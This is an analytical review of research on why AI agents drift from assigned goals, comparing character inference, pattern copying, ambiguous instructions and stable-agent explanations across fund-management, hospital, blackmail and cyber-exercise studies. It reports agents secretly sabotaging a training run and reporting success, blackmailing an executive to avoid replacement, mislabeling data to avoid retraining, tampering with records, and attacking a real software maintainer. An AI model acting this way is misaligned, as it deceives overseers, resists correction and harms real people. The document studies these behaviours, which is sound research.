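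Suppose a cheat passes 90% of the tests and an honest programmer passes 30%. However large k is, the last fraction can't exceed 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the odds on the cheat were 1 to 49, they would rise to at most 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. But this limit applies to a single kind of problem. If the gain carried over from each kind to the next, ten kinds would multiply the odds by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, making the cheat up to about 1,200 times as probable as the honest programmer.

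The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very improbable at first. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows with another simple system that an unrewarded trait can spread if it tends to accompany rewarded actions. For example, an agent could develop a habit of ignoring warnings if the attempts that ignored them happened to finish more tasks. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a process in which the starting point still matters, because behaviours that are already common gain the most. That gives developers a reason to establish a good character before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

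The Assistant might also change gradually without another character replacing it. In a comment on the post by Marks and colleagues, one reader quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario about future AI in which training on long tasks slowly distorts the meaning of "honest" until a convenient falsehood no longer counts as a lie. The agent would still be playing the Assistant, but the Assistant would no longer resemble any character in the pre-training text, so human writing would be a poor guide to how it would respond to a memo.

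## Do working agents take on aims from what they read, and is character inference the reason?

Working agents sometimes read text that favours a goal and then pursue it, though nobody assigned it to them. In the experiments so far, newer models have mostly ignored hostile emails and news, but several have carried on with a goal they found in a log of earlier work. Character inference could explain this, but the model could also be copying the pattern of the log, or its instructions could have left room for the new goal. It could also be a stable agent that kept the same aims but revised its beliefs about what to do because of what it read.

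### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The developer instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of these goals, so the researchers could measure the agent's priorities by its purchases. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. In one email, the sender argued that the agent could help pension funds by putting profit before emissions. None of the messages included an order to change its goal.

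The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent spends 80% of its budget on stocks that fit its goal without the pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models in the test, both scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

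Much of this drift looks like a reasonable reading of vague instructions. A human manager whose clients keep asking for cleaner investments might well buy some. The stronger models also responded most to the firmer wording, which suggests that they were interpreting their instructions. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages appealing to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands for a change. An agent that already cared about these things would respond this way without becoming a different character.

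Firm instructions weren't enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, it pursued profit for up to 64 quarters as a step towards cutting emissions, then had to notice that the fund was large enough and switch to cutting them. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. When the researchers added pressure and asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with its instructions. The change therefore went beyond its trading habits, although it may just have been confused about which phase it was in.

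To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This removed most of the drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They conclude that copying patterns is the main mechanism, but call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

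That test is weak evidence about aims, because an agent that fails to invest also counts as having drifted. An agent that answers in gibberish gets the maximum drift score without wanting profit. The result is good evidence that models copy the form of their earlier turns, which is easier than taking on a goal.

### Taking over another agent's log

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with newer models and firm instructions to maximise profit. GPT-4o-mini still drifted, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

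The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards low-emission stocks and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini kept buying the wrong stocks. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason in writing usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued profit.

A log showing drift therefore changed what Qwen and Gemini did, although 30 quarters of emails and news had not. Simulator theory predicts this because an agent's own earlier actions should be the strongest evidence about its character, but copying would also produce it. In one run Qwen picked up a reason along with the trades, writing of "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", but it could have copied that too.

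The stable-agent explanation isn't ruled out either. The simulation sends approving messages to an agent that has drifted, so the log would have contained signs that people liked the fund's new direction. A new manager who read those messages might conclude that the firm had changed its mind. Removing the praise from the log would test this.

The drift score can also be misleading, because Menon and colleagues measure how much of the portfolio is in the wrong stocks. Suppose every quarter brings the same amount of money, and GPT-4o-mini spent all of it on low-emission stocks for 30 quarters. If the next agent invests correctly for ten quarters but never sells the old stocks, its score is still 30/40, or 0.75.

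Something similar happened when the goal changed after 32 quarters. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its score down to zero. In a run without a handover, Qwen called two low-emission stocks a drag on returns and prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". A character who had come to care about emissions probably wouldn't describe those stocks that way.

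Qwen's remark sounds like a complaint about unclear instructions, although its instructions did mention selling. Menon and colleagues tested clarity separately by removing the line that told agents to use their whole budget, including money already invested. GPT-5-mini drifted without the line but consistently recovered when it was included. The line made little difference to most of the other models, so unclear instructions can't explain much of their drift.

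In another test, each model built up its own history by managing the fund for profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions, without sending any message about the change. Qwen and the standard version of Claude consistently failed to switch to the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched too, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

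After the rewrite, the log looks like the work of an agent that has ignored its instructions for 15 quarters. A model that inferred its character from the log would expect the agent to ignore them again, and a model that copied its old trades would behave the same way. Claude with reasoning treated the log as a mistake to correct, as a stable agent would. A conscientious character might also do that, but the model would have to get the conscientiousness from somewhere other than the log.

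A general disregard for the developer's instructions is a poor explanation of Qwen's drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting a contrary order from the user directly after the developer's instructions, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in all ten runs. Qwen followed the developer next most often, while the Gemini models and standard Claude mostly followed the user. Qwen therefore handled an open conflict fairly well, yet it drifted after reading a log. Copying and character inference remain possible explanations.

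Character inference has trouble explaining the results of a hospital version of the experiment. The agent orders the queue in an emergency room and is instructed to put insured patients first, whatever their condition. Reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity push it to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, every model except Qwen largely returned to the instructed order. If character inference were the reason for drift, the drift should have been more persistent here than in the fund, because the Assistant's training should favour a humane character and a log of putting the sickest first would be further evidence for one. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models returned to the instructed order because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent can also reorder the queue at any time, without having to sell old holdings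 as it would in the fund. They ran only five simulations per condition.

### Bedtime stories and a shared pot

*The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stories make agents more cooperative. Four copies of Llama-3.1-70B played five rounds of a game in which each player receives ten tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 15 tokens instead of ten. But a player gets back only 0.375 (1.5/4) of each token it contributes, so it always earns more in a single round by contributing nothing.

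Before the game, each agent received one of eight stories about cooperation or one of four controls: two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise its own reward, and no instruction at all. When all four players had the same prompt, those with stories about teamwork gave clearly more than those with nonsense stories or the selfish instruction. When a program that never gave anything replaced one player, contributions fell whatever the story, so the agents were also responding to one another.

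When the players had a random mixture of prompts, those with the selfish instruction earned the most and those with cooperative stories earned less. The paper describes this as a reversal of the effect, but the payoffs could reverse even if each story influenced its player as much as before. A player who gives all ten tokens when the others give none ends the round with 3.75, while each of the others has 13.75.

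The experiment doesn't show how a story would affect an agent that merely came across it. The prompt stated that the agent's mother had read it the story every night and that the story influenced its behaviour, which is close to an order to act on the story. Großmann and colleagues point out that the stories are also full of words about teamwork, and that the cause of the effect is unclear. If the agents had inferred a generous character, they should also have been more generous in a task unrelated to pots or tokens.

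### Gemini finds its old objections

In a more recent experiment, an agent read documents about its own supposed past. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the part of lead research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The project team planned to train a model with a method that would remove internal representations connected with introspection. Gemini learned from office messages that it had already objected twice and that the project lead had restricted its posting rights. It reasoned that cancelling the run openly would fail, so it planted a file that made the training method do nothing. It then let the run finish and reported success.

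Those objections were part of the simulation, and Gemini had never made them. It still acted on them, interfering secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Character inference explains this well, because a record of the agent's own protests is evidence that it cares about the issue and has run out of permitted ways to object.

But many other models intervened in the same scenario, usually without hiding it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so openly in 13 of 20 runs, and 10 of the 12 models tested never interfered secretly. These models may have cared about the welfare of AI systems before they read anything, in which case they learned from the messages only that protest had failed. Running the scenario with a colleague's name on the objections would show how much the agent's supposed history contributed to the interventions.

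The stable-agent explanation is more convincing in another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which models had to label transcripts of an AI refusing its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would help train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When it was told this about the label "compliant" instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%.

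Only the stated consequence had changed, so the model was probably acting on a preference it already had. A stricter definition of compliance reduced errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in about three quarters of cases, mostly because it refused. The vague definition had made the preference easier to act on but had not created it.

Lynch and colleagues also put agents on the laptop of a startup founder who had moved $35,000 of company money to a personal account and wanted to hide this from investors. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it first helped the founder, then found clearer evidence of fraud and warned the investors not to rely on the founder's figures. Similar documents can apparently produce an accomplice or a whistleblower, as the heater memo example suggested. But a stable agent with ordinary scruples might also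 help at first and change sides when the evidence became clearer.

### Does the agent think it is in a story?

If agents behave badly only because they think the scenario is fictional, experiments like these exaggerate the danger in real offices. Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), using a version of the blackmail test described earlier with a company executive as the target. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In the 107 of 500 runs where it said the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time, compared with 6.5% in the 324 runs where it said it was in an evaluation.

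The fiction explanation seems to predict the opposite. But a model that recognises a safety test has a reason to behave well, while one that takes itself for a character in a thriller may have a reason to behave badly, and the notice didn't offer fiction as an option. The model also sorted its own runs into the two groups, so it may have called the scene real in the runs where it was already inclined to blackmail. Anthropic warns that stated reasoning may not reveal what a model believes.

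The notice itself greatly reduced blackmail. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in at least 86% of runs. With it, the figures imply a rate of 16% to 30%, depending on what the model did in the 69 runs where it reached no conclusion. Asking an agent whether the scene is real therefore changes the behaviour that its answer is supposed to explain.

The emails may also have led models to blackmail because they resembled the plot of a thriller, with the executive's affair placed close to the plan to replace the model. Willison highlighted Anthropic's own comparison with Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later. But when Anthropic kept the affair and removed the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, no model resorted to blackmail.

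Other variations suggest that models had different reasons for the same act. When the models had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's plans and were threatened with replacement, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 96%. Anthropic then removed the assigned goal and changed the emails so that the replacement would have the same priorities. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing entirely, as a stable agent would if it had only been protecting its task. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Nobody had given it the aim of survival, so familiar stories about AI are one possible source of that aim.

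### An attack on a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, faced the same question after an incident in July 2026. In a security exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

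The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with simulated replays. They stopped the run just before the model submitted its code. They edited the summary of the model's work so far, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real, and then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

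With about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples. Apparently, an order to stop affected the model's behavior far more than the information that it was about to harm somebody.

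This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the maintainer was fictional. A stable agent with good aims would have revised its beliefs and stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model engaged in motivated reasoning to finish the task. The invalid arguments they found always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file.

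The result is also consistent with character inference. The summary describes an agent that has prepared an attack and is about to launch it. Adding that the victim is real does not make the agent seem kinder, and might even make it seem crueller. A direct question makes the text resemble an interview, where a more careful character is likely to answer. But safety training that works better on questions than on long tasks would produce the same gap, and Järviniemi and colleagues propose this as the cause. Giving the model the same facts before it had planned any attack would help separate these explanations.

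In September 2026, Anthropic described incidents in which its Claude models reached the real internet during exercises that were supposed to be offline. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In replays, clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed the model's actions, although it stopped when the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the long log that had preceded them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system, so something in the log had biased the original model's interpretation.

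Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified a company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its instructions had not specified which systems it could attack, and that ambiguity, together with a fairly stable agent, explains most of what happened here.

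Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models also suspected a test of their alignment more often, which could explain some of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely because it believed its tool results were fabricated, as it stated in 89% of runs. Suspicion made no clear difference to whether Gemini secretly sabotaged the training run, which it did in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and four of the eight where it didn't.

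### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies kept a goal the same while changing who seemed to hold it. An experimenter could do this in the stock-trading simulation. The agent's instructions are to maximise profit and to sell any stock that no longer serves this goal. Before trading, it reads a page of notes about three decisions. In each, the writer bought a low-emission stock that was expected to earn less and left this out of the report to the client. In the starting version, the notes are in the first person and a header identifies them as the agent's own.

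The other versions describe the same decisions and reasons but change one feature at a time. One changes only the header, which now attributes the notes to an AI agent at an unrelated fund. Two more versions start from that one. The first changes the author to a human, and the second turns the notes into a short story. Another version takes the agent's own notes and changes them from first person to third, so "I bought" becomes "the agent bought". A control group reads notes of the same length about office furniture.

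Afterwards, the agent writes to a client about an account that contains a billing error in the fund's favour. The error has nothing to do with emissions, but a character who keeps things from clients might not mention it. The experimenter also repeats the starting version with vague instructions, while all the other comparisons in the table use the firm ones.

| Change | Character inference | Copying of patterns | Ambiguous instructions | Stable agent revising beliefs |
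|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm instructions replace vague ones | Less drift, but some remains | Some drift remains | Drift disappears | Drift disappears, unless the notes make low-emission stocks look more profitable |
| Attribution: another fund's agent wrote the notes | Much less drift | No change | No drift in either version | No change, if the facts are equally relevant |
| Voice: "the agent bought" replaces "I bought" | Little change | Less drift | No drift in either version | No change |
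| Author: a human at the other fund wrote the notes | Slightly less drift | No change | No drift in either version | No change, if both writers seem equally reliable |
| Genre: the other fund's notes become a short story | More or less drift, perhaps with other traits of fictional AIs | Less drift | No drift in either version | Less drift, if the agent had relied on the notes as fact |
| The client's account contains a billing error | More concealment after the agent's own notes than in the control group | Same as the control group | Same as the control group | Same as the control group |

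The header and the pronoun most clearly distinguish character inference from copying. If the agent is inferring who it is, the header should matter a lot and the pronoun very little. The pronoun should matter more if the agent is copying text that looks like its own.

The experiment would need more runs than most of these studies used. By usual statistical standards, distinguishing a drift rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 runs of each version, whereas Menon and colleagues typically had ten. After each run, the experimenter should also ask separate copies of the agent whether the scene was real, a test or a story, because asking during the run could change the outcome, as Anthropic's notice did.

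If the header makes no difference, the model may have inferred who wrote the notes from their style instead, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. The experimenter should therefore also ask the separate copies who wrote the notes. If their answers attribute the other fund's notes to the agent itself, continued drift is compatible with character inference, and the experimenter needs a header that changes this attribution.
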